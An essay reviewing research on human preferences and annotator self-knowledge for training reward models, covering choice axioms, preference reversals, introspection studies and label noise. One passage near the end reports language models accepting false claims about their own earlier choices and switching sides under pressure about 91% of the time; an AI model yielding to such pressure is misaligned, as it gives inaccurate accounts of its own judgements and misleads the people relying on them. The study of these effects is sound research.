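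Hayek later made a similar point about rules. Small children speak grammatically long before they can state a rule of grammar, if they ever can. He uses "rule" to mean a regularity in how someone acts, which she may know only in the sense that she normally conforms to it. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, he argues that people succeed largely because they follow rules they did not design and often could not state, and that these rules adapt them to circumstances beyond anyone's knowledge.

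The woman's silence about the lemons is irrelevant for Samuelson's purposes. Hayek gives a reason to respect a habit that someone can't explain, because it may reflect more experience than she has had herself. But a manufacturer who ignores the price of tin loses money, and Hayek thought that customs last when the groups that keep them do well. An annotator who follows a silly rule about condolences loses nothing by it, so Hayek's argument gives us much less reason to trust her.

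### The last apple

A guest at dinner sees one apple left in the bowl and takes nothing. If there had been a second apple, she would have taken the first. This breaks Samuelson's rule, and no ranking of taking nothing, taking the first apple and taking the second apple fits both choices. But she is only being polite by not taking the last apple.

Amartya Sen, whose example this is, argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without looking beyond them, to something such as the person's objectives, values or norms. One reply is that "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different options, and that the inconsistency disappears once we describe them properly. That is right, but to describe them properly we have to know that it matters to her whether the apple is the last one and that, say, the colour of the bowl doesn't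 matter. If we instead treat every change of circumstance as a new option, nobody can ever be inconsistent, and we can learn nothing about her next choice from her past ones.

Even perfectly consistent choices can fail to reveal what she values. Suppose another guest also declines the last apple, but because apples make her mouth itch. A host who records only what they took will conclude that both prefer nothing to an apple. When he fills the bowl the next week, the first guest takes an apple and the second declines again.

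Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a worse case, in which a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges. A utility function that gives a value of one to exactly that sequence fits her purchases perfectly but is useless for predicting what she will buy tomorrow. They also cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that is harder to dismiss. People's behaviour fits both the theory that they pursue what they want and the theory that they want the opposite and reliably fail to get it. Preferring the simpler theory doesn't rule out the second. Observers have to assume something about how people go wrong, and they can't learn it from the choices.

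### When choosing and pricing disagree

Revealed preference theory also assumes that it doesn't matter how we ask. If the woman prefers the harbour to the lemons, she should also be willing to pay more for it. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs of bets. One pair was:

- P bet: a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1
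- $ bet: a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2

On average the two bets pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates picked the bet they would rather play from each of several pairs. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for. They chose the P bet about half the time. Of the students, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the $ bet every time they had chosen the P bet over it. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83% of the students never made it.

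If the students had been careless, both kinds of reversal should have been common. They weren't indifferent between the bets either, because when they rated how strongly they preferred the bet they chose, on a four-point scale, their ratings were just as high when they later reversed as when they didn't.

Because these bets were imaginary, Lichtenstein and Slovic ran another experiment in which 14 students played for real money, with long instructions and reminders of their earlier answers. Six always reversed their preferences and five sometimes did. The researchers transcribed an interview with one student who had preferred a P bet to a $ bet three times, but whose final prices were 400 points for the P bet and 550 for the $ bet. Someone could sell him the $ bet for 550 points, let him swap it for the P bet he prefers, and buy that back for 400. He would then have neither bet and 150 fewer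 points, and the same trades could be repeated. Of the 11 students interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three changed only after hearing about a trick of this sort. The other two insisted that their answers showed how they really felt.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people use different methods to price bets and to choose between them. A person setting a price starts with the amount she could win and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little, which inflates the price of the $ bet. Choosing between two bets offers no such starting point. One student said a bet's worth to him had changed when he saw it alone, because he wasn't comparing it with anything.

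The effect persisted in a Las Vegas casino, where 87% of the players who chose the P bet in one pair put a higher price on the $ bet. It also persisted in experiments by the economists David Grether and Charles Plott, who expected to explain it away and listed thirteen ways it might be an artefact, including that the earlier experimenters were psychologists. Experimenters eventually eliminated it in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

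From such results Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering. Slovic borrows a story about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them and another as they are, but the third says that they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks preferences are often like the third umpire's pitches. This doesn't mean that people want nothing in particular. Everyone in these experiments preferred more money to less. But if two reasonable ways of asking give opposite rankings, then neither ranking can be treated as the person's real one without some further argument. (Constructed preferences in annotation data raise the same difficulty, and a later section deals with how to detect them.)

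### When an intuition breaks an axiom

Maurice Allais, a French economist, doubted that the axioms described rational people. In 1952 he gave Savage a problem of roughly this form. A lottery has a hundred tickets, and you choose first between A and B, then between C and D.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
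| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people pick A, which is certain, over B, and then D over C. But C and D are A and B without an 89% chance of $1 million, and Weber explains in *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* that under expected utility theory, a consequence common to both gambles should make no difference. If u is utility and u(nothing) is 0, preferring A to B means that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million). Preferring D to C means the reverse, so no utility function fits both choices.

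Savage himself picked A and D. He then laid the problem out as numbered tickets and saw that tickets 12 to 100 made no difference to either choice. He asked himself whether he would give up a certain fortune for a ten-in-eleven chance of a larger one, decided he wouldn't, and switched from D to C. He wrote, "I have corrected an error", although he still felt drawn to his first answer.

Allais would say there was no error. If you choose gamble B and draw ticket 1, you lose a fortune you could have had for certain, whereas with gamble D you were probably going to get nothing anyway. The last 89 tickets matter because they determine which of these situations you are in.

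Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky put the dispute to 29 people in 1974. They asked them to choose an option in each pair, gave them an argument for the opposite choice, and asked again. The most common pattern of choices still violated the axiom. However, the sample was very small and the choices were hypothetical.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, ran a more elaborate experiment with 110 people, most of them students, and real payments. They first showed people six axioms as pictures and asked whether they wanted each one to make choices for them. About 85% said yes to any given axiom, and about 10% said yes to rules designed to be the opposite of the axioms. People then chose among lotteries and often broke the axioms, and those who had endorsed an axiom broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Finally, they were shown each conflict and could change their choices,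 drop the axiom or leave both unchanged.

In 47% of the 468 conflicts, people changed their choices to fit the axiom. They dropped the axiom in 13% and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. These rates differed widely between axioms. Under one axiom, if you pick an option from three, you should still pick it when one of the others is removed (the rule that Sen's polite guest breaks). When people broke this rule in choices between lotteries, where manners are not a factor, they changed their choices 78% of the time. For independence, the axiom at issue in the Allais problem, they changed their choices only 34% of the time, dropped the axiom 16% of the time and left the conflict unresolved 47% of the time.

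In an online version with 500 people, those who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop independence. Those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either. So it isn't clear that careful thought leads people to Savage's answer.

*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts this method, which teaches the axioms in the abstract, with one advocated by Humphrey and Kruse, who confront participants directly. In an experiment of the direct kind at the University of Osnabrück, 147 people made choices in an Allais-type problem for real money and then read an argument against what they had chosen. Savage's argument persuaded 32 of the 60 who had broken the axiom to obey it, while Allais's argument persuaded 31 of the 87 who had obeyed it to adopt his pattern. The share of people who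 broke the axiom therefore barely changed from about 41%. Since nobody read both arguments, some people may only have been agreeing with the last thing they read.

I think an intuition that conflicts with a rule of rational choice should give way if the person rejects it after seeing the conflict clearly. Most people seem to reject intuitions that conflict with the rule about a third option, at least with lotteries. They are much more divided about independence, and the evidence doesn't justify calling everyone who sticks with A and D mistaken. Whoever is right, a dataset that stores only first answers will contain many that people would take back, and it won't show which ones.

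### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

Savage's axioms also require people to be able to rank everything, with ties allowed. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that two items can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such items "on a par".

An annotator may find neither of two messages better even though they aren't equally good. Suppose she compares the condolence message about the tomatoes with another that reads, "Your dad told me my tomatoes looked like marbles. He was right, and I'll miss him." The first is tender, and the second might make the bereaved colleague laugh. She thinks carefully and finds neither better. If they were equally good, any small improvement to the second should make it better than the first. But when someone improves its rhythm slightly, she agrees that it is better than before and still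 wouldn't say that it beats the first.

This argument doesn't rule out that the messages can't be compared at all. To rule that out, Chang imagines a chain of painters, each slightly better than the last, from a hopeless one up to Michelangelo. Mozart was clearly a greater artist than the hopeless painter, so those two are comparable. If no single small improvement can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this works only because "comparable" is vague. One could argue in the same way that a single grain is a heap, since taking away a grain never turns a heap into something else. The objection to the chain seems strong, but it doesn't affect the case of the two messages, where the annotator still can't call either one better or call them equal.

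If the protocol forces the annotator to choose, it records a win for whichever message she picks. If annotators split evenly between the tomato message and the second message, the reward model gives both the same score, treating them as equal. Suppose an improved version of the second message beats the original 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula then scores it 0.4 higher than the original, so it should also beat the tomato message 60% of the time. But if the tomato message and the second message are on a par, annotators may still split evenly between the tomato message and the improved version, and then no set of scores, one per message, can fit all three results. A tie button would only record the messages as equal.

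Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving each option a range of values or several separate scores, so that a model can represent gaps in people's preferences. Ranges may not be enough, because Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* offers a proof that they are incompatible with options being on a par.

### What a preference leaves out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even a complete and consistent ranking would miss most of what matters. They call preference a "thin" concept because it contains only the idea that one thing is better than another. People judge with "thick" concepts, such as honesty, humour or helpfulness, which describe a thing as well as evaluating it. Suppose one annotator prefers the tomato message because it sounds honest and another because it makes no demands. They agree about this pair but will disagree about an honest message that ends by asking for a reply,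 and a record of their first choice doesn't reveal this difference.

To judge whether a message is helpful, someone has to work out what its reader is trying to do and whether the message would help. Treating helpfulness, honesty and similar concepts as features with weights leaves out this reasoning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose modelling a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options under each concept separately, weighs those evaluations against each other where she can, and then decides. They doubt that her decisions alone would reveal the concepts, and suggest taking a rough version of what such words mean from language models, which have learned it from human writing.

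This is a research plan that their paper doesn't test. It should work best when someone has a word for what she is responding to, even if she didn't think to use it. The annotator who says "warmth" but always picks the message that asks for nothing would be harder to model, because the meaning of "warmth" would mislead the model about her choices.

They also recommend giving more weight to decisions that people made after longer deliberation. That seems sensible for the Allais problem, since Savage needed time to see what he had done. But it would give less weight to the decision of the nurse, who answered the old man at once.

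## How accurately can people report the criteria behind their judgements?

The simplest way to learn an annotator's criteria is to ask her, but a sincere answer can still be wrong. Psychologists have tested how accurately people explain their choices in situations where the researchers know, or can work out, what influenced the choice.

### Stockings and a messy crib

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson describe asking 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewer brought it up.

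Two of their other studies are closer to annotators' work. They gave 152 students an extract from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a passage about the baby's messy crib, which made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract. But 86% of those who had read the passage said it added to the effect. In the other study, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. He was warm in one version and cold in another. Most students who saw the cold version found his accent irritating, and students said it had made them like him less. The accent was the same in both versions, so their dislike of him must have made it irritating. An annotator who finds an answer disappointing, gives it a low score for tone and then blames the tone for the disappointment could be making the same mistake.

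Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain their choices by applying general theories about what usually causes what. In several of the studies, people who had only read or heard about the situation predicted much the same effects as the participants reported, and were wrong in the same ways. Polanyi said that people can know things they cannot put into words, and Nisbett and Wilson add that people sometimes make claims about their own thinking that go beyond what they can know.

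Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. They also accept that some shoppers in their stocking study may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. But it's hard to see how a shopper could have known about the effect. It appears only in the combined choices of many people, and a woman who saw one arrangement couldn't tell whether she would have picked a different pair if the stockings had been arranged differently. Position also isn't a criterion, because it isn't a feature of the stockings. The shoppers overlooked a bias, but they had no true criterion to report because the stockings didn't differ.

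### Defending a choice you did not make

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a way to test one person's explanation of one choice. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but for three of the fifteen pairs he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. People noticed only about 13% of these swaps at the time, a failure the researchers called choice blindness. One participant explained a choice by saying "I like earrings", although the woman they had originally chosen wasn't wearing any.

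Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried a similar trick on annotators. Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website where researchers find participants, and gave each 20 pairs of chatbot replies from the data that Bai and colleagues collected. After ten of the choices, Wu showed participants a single reply, told them they had selected it as the better one, and asked them to explain why. In four of those ten cases, it was the reply they had rejected. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people never objected at all.

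One participant had preferred a reply that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The screen then showed the other reply, which described Lucifer as a planet itself, brighter than anything in the sky except the sun and moon. The participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

Most of the answers were less striking than that. Wu had language models sort them by which reply they described, then checked the results by hand.

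| Response to the swap | Number of swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detected: the participant objected | 18 (9%) | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Accepted: the reasons fit the reply on the screen | 42 (21%) | Praise for a list of steps that only the reply on the screen contained |
| Recall: the reasons fit the reply originally chosen | 69 (34.5%) | Praise for details about Columbus that only the chosen reply contained |
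| Generic: the reasons fit either reply | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |

The 91% is therefore much larger than the 21% of people who clearly invented reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Wu takes the Recall answers as a sign that people had detected the swap but couldn't say so, though they may just not have reread the screen. Either way, they were describing the reply they had picked. We can learn little from the Generic answers, because they would suit almost any reply.

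The design also made swaps easy to miss. The justification page showed no side-by-side comparison and didn't label the reply as A or B, so participants had to remember two unfamiliar texts. Nine participants who had objected to nothing described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards, so some people noticed more than they reported at the time. The study had only 50 participants, all from one website, and the rate among professional annotators could be quite different.

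Many participants may also have had weak preferences. Their choices matched the labels in the original data only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People tend to have firmer views on moral questions. Wu reports that when experimenters secretly reversed people's answers to such questions, participants noticed between a third and a half of the reversals.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

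Wu also tested what happens when many of the recorded choices are wrong. This experiment used 160,800 comparisons from the same data and two kinds of reward model, one about 23 times the size of the other. Before training, Wu reversed a random share of the labels so that the rejected reply counted as the winner.

When Wu reversed about 16% of the labels for the smaller model, or about 33% for the larger one, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected replies fell by half. A developer could easily miss this damage, because developers usually check how often the preferred reply gets the higher score, however narrowly. For the smaller model, reversing 10% of the labels lowered that rate by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5.

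Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores changed the smaller model's verdict on 40% of the test pairs, while reversing those on the 30% with the widest gaps changed it on 23%. Annotators are probably least reliable about close calls, so their errors may fall on the pairs where wrong labels affect the model most.

In a last test, Wu sampled varying numbers of replies from a language model, up to 64 per request, and selected the one that each reward model scored highest. When half of the training labels had been reversed, the selected replies were no better than random ones, because such labels contain no information about which reply is better. But the top score still rose with the number of candidates, as the highest of a larger set of numbers generally will, so someone watching only the scores would think that the selection was working. These reward models also used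 length as a crude substitute for quality, tending to score longer replies higher.

None of this shows that annotators' labels are wrong. An ordinary platform records the annotator's click directly, so failing to notice a trick on the next screen doesn't change her label. The experiment with corrupted labels shows how much it matters if her click was close to arbitrary.

Replacing the annotators with language models may not solve the problem, because Wu found related weaknesses in fifteen models released in 2024 and 2025. When told calmly that they had picked the reply they had rejected, nine models almost always corrected the claim, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 1.5% of the time when its first answer included its reasons, but 52% of the time when that answer contained only its choice. It had apparently been checking the claim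 against its written reasons. Under open pressure to reconsider, the typical model switched sides about 91% of the time.

### Verdicts that outlast their reasons

The moral dumbfounding that Railton tries to explain is best known from a 2000 study in which Jonathan Haidt and colleagues interviewed students about several stories. One was about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students said this was wrong and mentioned inbreeding or emotional damage. When the interviewer pointed out that the story excluded both, many students gave up each reason in turn but kept the verdict. They said they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong. Haidt concluded that moral verdicts usually come from quick intuitions, and that people look for reasons afterwards.

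Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman dispute this in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015). They asked people whether they believed the affair had been harmless, and people tended not to. Readers don't have to accept a story's claim that such an affair would do no damage, and those who doubt it have a good reason to disapprove. Other people thought incest is wrong even when it harms nobody. That is also a reason, though an interviewer waiting to hear about harm may not count it. Once the researchers set aside everyone who endorsed a reason of either kind, very few dumbfounded people remained.

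Cillian McHugh and colleagues (2020) replied that endorsing a reason doesn't show that a verdict rests on it. When they excluded only people who had both endorsed the reason and mentioned it in their own words, they found dumbfounding again. Someone who picks "it could have harmed them" from a list may be recognising the criterion she used all along, or accepting a respectable one because it is listed. The same doubt applies to the annotator who agreed with her supervisor's suggestion that a colleague shouldn't presume to know the family's religion.

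### What a fair test of self-knowledge requires

Ben Newell and David Shanks reviewed experiments like these in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014). They concluded that the evidence for unconscious influences was weak, largely because researchers had tested awareness badly. In their view, a test of awareness should focus on the information that drove the choice. People should take it during the choice or as soon as possible afterwards, with the same cues they had when choosing. Their answers shouldn't depend on irrelevant factors, such as how willing they are to speak up.

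It isn't clear that shoppers in the stockings study were asked about the right information. They may well have examined the pairs from left to right, comparing each with the best so far. If the latest pair tends to win such comparisons, a shopper who says she chose the last pair because it seemed better is correctly reporting what decided her. The pair's position explains only why she looked at it last. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply to the stockings case, makes the related objection that sceptics about introspection have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself.

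Wu's annotators could see only one of the two replies when they explained their choices, so they lacked cues they had used to choose. A fairer test would keep both replies on the screen, as many annotation platforms do.

A question can also be too broad to reveal what someone knows. Psychologists use a card game in which two decks offer large wins but lose money in the long run, while two others offer smaller wins but make money. In 1997 Antoine Bechara and colleagues reported that players began to favour the good decks before they knew why. They had asked players what they knew and felt about the game. Tiago Maia and James McClelland later asked detailed questions about each deck and found that players who were choosing well nearly always knew which decks were better.

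### Weighing nine attributes

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for accurate self-knowledge. It reports five studies with 1,144 people. In three of the studies, participants made 100 choices between two options, which were imaginary rental homes or, in one study, real films. A table described both options on nine attributes, which for the homes included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then rated how much they had cared about each attribute. The researchers fitted statistical models to each person's choices to estimate how much each attribute had influenced them, and compared these estimates with the person's ratings.

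A correlation of 1 means that someone's ratings rise and fall exactly in line with the fitted weights, and 0 means that the two are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in the other and 0.57 for films. When Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, the scientists predicted an average of only 0.44. Three guessed 0.80, and nobody guessed higher.

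About half of the participants in the studies of homes had an easy task, because they had relied on a single attribute and only had to name it. Without participants who relied on one attribute, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. Participants were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes, for example whether they had given them finely graded weights or weighted all the relevant ones equally. Between 35% and 47% described their method correctly, compared with the roughly 17% expected from guessing.

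Morris and colleagues used the remaining two studies to test whether participants had no special insight and had worked out their weights by remembering their choices, as anyone else could have done. They paired new participants, called observers, with earlier ones. Each observer saw all 100 of the earlier participant's choices and then estimated that person's weights, with a bonus for accuracy that the original participants hadn't been offered. The observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the 0.80 and 0.57 of the people who had made the choices. Nisbett and Wilson had found no such advantage for participants over observers.

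Morris and colleagues think introspection is the most plausible explanation. They can't rule out that people were drawing on more ordinary private knowledge, such as memories of homes they had hated. But if such memories explained the result, people with more experience of choosing homes or films should have been more accurate, and they weren't.

Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect for some people to worse than chance for others. None of the traits the researchers measured predicted it, including people's own ratings of how well they understood themselves, so a company couldn't identify its most self-aware annotators by asking them.

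### Picking out your own policy

For decades, researchers have compared the weights people say they give to different features with the weights in a statistical model fitted to their judgements. Fitting a model to find which features someone's judgements depend on is called policy capturing, and the fitted weights are called the person's policy. *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (Harries, 1995) reviews this work and describes people's insight into their own policies as moderate. The average correlation between stated and fitted weights ranged from 0.2 in one study to about 0.7 in another. People usually overstated how many pieces of information they used. In a 1970 study, 98% of participants said they had used all four available pieces, but only 26% had.

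In *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, Reilly and Doherty (1992) had 77 students judge possible room-mates from descriptions with 6 or 12 features. They asked the students to state their weights and also gave them an easier task, picking out their own policy from a set. According to Harries, the students chose correctly far more often than chance would predict, as had participants in an earlier study by the same researchers.

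Harries repeated the test with British general practitioners, who had judged how likely they were to prescribe certain drugs to hypothetical patients. For each drug, the doctors had 13 pieces of information about a patient, but only about four influenced the average doctor. About ten months later, Harries showed each doctor 12 bar charts of fitted policies, one of which was the doctor's own, and allowed three guesses. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Of 30 doctors, 17 (57%) found their own policy for cholesterol-lowering drugs and 12 (40%) found it for migraine drugs.

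People can sometimes recognise their own policy when they can't state it accurately, because recognising it requires them to know and remember less. Suppose the annotator with the condolence messages divides 100 points between three criteria. She gives 50 to asking nothing of the reader, 30 to mentioning something particular and 20 to brevity, but her choices imply weights of 80, 15 and 5. She has greatly overstated the two minor criteria, as people in these studies often did. She then sees a chart of her fitted weights beside those of two colleagues, one who cares mainly about particulars and one who cares mainly about brevity. She easily picks out her own policy because it is the only one that puts asking nothing first. To do this, she needs to know which criterion matters most to her, but not by how much. The chart also reminds her of criteria she might not have thought of.

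The example also shows why recognition may not be evidence of hidden knowledge, because the annotator can find her fitted policy by looking for the one most like the policy she would have stated. Harries raises this possibility, and the results give it some support. Doctors who recognised their fitted policies weren't significantly better at stating them than doctors who didn't. They were also no better at recognising the weights they had stated ten months before than the weights Harries had calculated from their decisions.

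*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), a later article on this research, suggests that doctors may know what information they pay attention to but mistake it for what influences their decisions. In a second experiment, 30 of the doctors had to choose which information to look at for each patient. The information they looked at most was also what they rated as important, but it was often not what influenced their decisions. An annotator could spend a long time checking messages for religious phrases and remember this as her main criterion, when nearly all her choices depend on something else.

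If stated and fitted weights disagree, the fitted ones aren't necessarily right. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that both are attempts to reconstruct a policy, and either can fail. The annotator may say that it matters a lot whether a message mentions something particular about the dead man. She likes the mention of the tomatoes and hates the mention of the motorbike. A statistical model that gives "mentions something particular" a single weight will average these reactions and might put the weight near zero, in which case her own account would describe her judgements better than the model does.

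### Finding the attributes

The studies conflict less than they seem to, because they asked people about different things. Nisbett and Wilson asked about influences that hardly anyone would think of as reasons. Wu asked people to defend single choices between unfamiliar texts, many of which were probably close calls. In the studies by Morris and colleagues, participants had made 100 similar choices after being told to pay attention to how they were choosing. Nisbett and Wilson themselves allowed that people might report more accurately if someone alerted them in advance.

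For annotation, the most important difference is probably that Morris and colleagues named the nine attributes. Their participants had to say how much size or traffic had mattered, but didn't have to notice that homes differ in these ways. An annotator reading two condolence messages isn't given a list of attributes. She has to notice that one message asks something of the reader, recognize that other messages might do the same, and find words for it before she can say how much it counts. If she says "warmth" when her choices depend on whether the message makes demands, she has failed at one of these earlier steps, and the correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 don't show how often that happens. Morris and colleagues think it plausible that people are less aware of attributes that are presented less explicitly.

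The researchers already have data that could help. Before rating the attributes, participants described in their own words how they had chosen, but the published article doesn't analyse these descriptions. Even an analysis of them wouldn't show whether people can identify attributes for themselves, because the table had already shown participants the attributes' names 100 times.

A direct test could use pairs of condolence messages, written so that nine features vary independently, including length, religious language and whether the message asks for a reply. Half the participants would see a table of the features beside each pair, and the other half would see only the messages. After 100 choices, participants would explain in their own words what had guided them, and then rate the nine features from a list. Observers who had seen the same choices would answer the same questions.

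If the people without a table left out their most important features when using their own words, but then rated the list accurately, and more accurately than the observers did, they would have known what mattered to them once someone named it. A good checklist could then recover their criteria. If their ratings were also poor, while those of the people with a table were good, naming the features afterwards would be too late, and developers would learn more from such annotators' choices than from interviewing them. If people without a table did well even in their own words, free text would be less of a problem than it appears.

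The table might also change what people care about, so the researchers would have to check whether the two groups' fitted weights differed. They would also need to test how well the nine features predicted people's choices on held-out pairs. Otherwise, an annotator who correctly named a tenth feature would seem to have misreported her criteria.

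## How can an unexplained judgement be told from an arbitrary one?

The annotator who said only that message A sounded right may be good at judging condolences, or may have picked an arbitrary answer because the job required one. More answers can help to tell these possibilities apart, and researchers use four kinds of test.

| Test | With the condolence messages | What a good result leaves open |
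|---|---|---|
| Self-agreement | She judges the same pairs again some weeks later | She may have a stable bias, or remember her answers |
| Agreement between judges | Other people judge the pairs without conferring | They may all share the bias |
| Predicting an outcome | Someone finds out which message comforted its reader more | Comfort may not be the only thing that matters |
| Irrelevant changes | The messages swap sides, or the instructions use different words | She may be sensitive to a change that nobody tried |

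Two annotators who disagree may each have a firm judgement, so their disagreement does not show that either is judging arbitrarily. If one annotator contradicts herself about a pair of items, she either has no firm judgement about it or has changed her mind.

### What 80% self-agreement implies

Suppose the annotator judges 100 pairs of messages, judges them again a month later and gives the same answer for 80 of them. Assume that she has a fixed underlying judgement about each pair, and that each answer matches it with probability p, independently of her other answers. Her two answers about a pair are the same if both match her underlying judgement or if neither does, so:

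self-agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Setting this to 0.8 gives p = (1 + √0.6)/2, or about 0.89, so even a perfect model of her underlying judgements would predict her next answer only about 89% of the time. A model that predicts 87% of her answers is close to that limit, although 87% would be disappointing for an annotator who never contradicted herself.

The 89% ceiling assumes that she is equally unreliable about every pair. Suppose instead that she is certain about 60 pairs and answers at random on the other 40. She will agree with herself on all of the 60 and about 20 of the 40, which is 80% again. But the best possible model will predict only 80% of her answers, because her random answers are unpredictable. The ceiling could therefore be anywhere from 80% to 89%, and narrowing it down would require asking her about each pair more than twice. If she remembers her first answers, the estimate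 will be too high.

The ceiling limits how well a model can predict an annotator's judgements, but the model can still be right more often than she is. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a 1970 study in which Goldberg fitted a statistical model to the diagnoses of each of 29 clinicians. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, apparently because they applied each clinician's criteria consistently.

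### Wavering over kidneys

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same moral questions many times. In their larger experiment, participants chose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. They answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features in varying positions. The analysis covers the 52 people who gave at least 300 answers.

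People gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three easy questions and 86% to 88% of the time on the three hard ones. In one hard question, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years, while patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they would be able to work. The answers split 53% to 47%. Guessing could produce a similar split, but most people had a view about these patients, and their views differed. The average participant gave her usual answer 86% of the time, whereas someone who tossed a coin for all 20 presentations would average about 59%, because the measure counts whichever side comes up more often.

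The 86% is closer to p, the probability that an annotator gives her usual answer, than to self-agreement. An annotator with a p of 86% would agree with herself on a single retest only about 76% of the time.

Boerstler and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much priority that person gave each patient. The closer two patients were in priority, the less stable the person's answers were when choosing between them. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, because on the question above, answers that went against a person's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the rest. Some people may have been indifferent, which the researchers point out could itself be a stable attitude.

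They also fitted a separate model to each session's answers. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of different people agreed on about 73%. The difference is small, but each session had only 60 answers, which limited how closely the models could agree. When the researchers simulated someone who followed a fixed rule perfectly, the models for different sessions still agreed only 89% of the time.

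Without retests, agreement between people is hard to interpret. Bai and colleagues agreed with their workers on about 63% of pairs. If everyone was equally reliable and trying to report the same judgement, each person matched it about 75% of the time, and a majority of five would match it about 90% of the time. But 63% could also come from two groups that apply different standards perfectly consistently. Averaging would recover the shared judgement in the first case, but in the second it would only show which group was larger.

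### A greeting that scored 10, 50 and 100

Most annotation datasets contain few repeats. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two that contain some, and argue that developers should find out whether annotators' answers are preferences at all before working out how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of answer:

- A *non-attitude* comes from someone who has no preference and answers because the task requires it. Her answers vary on retest, and developers should drop them or give them less weight.
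- A *constructed preference* changes with the wording. It carries some information, but developers should improve the question.
- A *measurement artefact* comes from a fault in the process, for example when someone misreads the task. Developers should fix the task or screen the annotators.
- A *genuine preference* reflects the annotator's values or tastes, although she may not have settled it fully. Developers should train on it, and should preserve disagreements between people who hold different ones.

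Ghafouri and colleagues propose distinguishing unexplained judgements from arbitrary ones by checking whether an annotator's answers stay the same over time, under equivalent wordings and in a different order, and whether she judges related items consistently.

One of their datasets, PRISM, contains people's ratings of chatbot replies. Of 683 pairs of near-identical items rated by the same person, 136 had scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In many of these the replies differed slightly, so the researchers kept only the 44 in which the prompt, the reply and the model were the same. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral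 answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

I find the inconsistency more convincing than the labels. All 44 cases were unstable, so the researchers had to separate them mainly by content, and they usually called a case a non-attitude if they couldn't think of a plausible preference behind it. This test is risky for tacit judgements, because there may be a criterion that no observer has found yet. They are probably right about "Hello", although the conversations around it may have differed. Because they examined only inconsistent cases, the 25 out of 44 doesn't show how common non-attitudes are.

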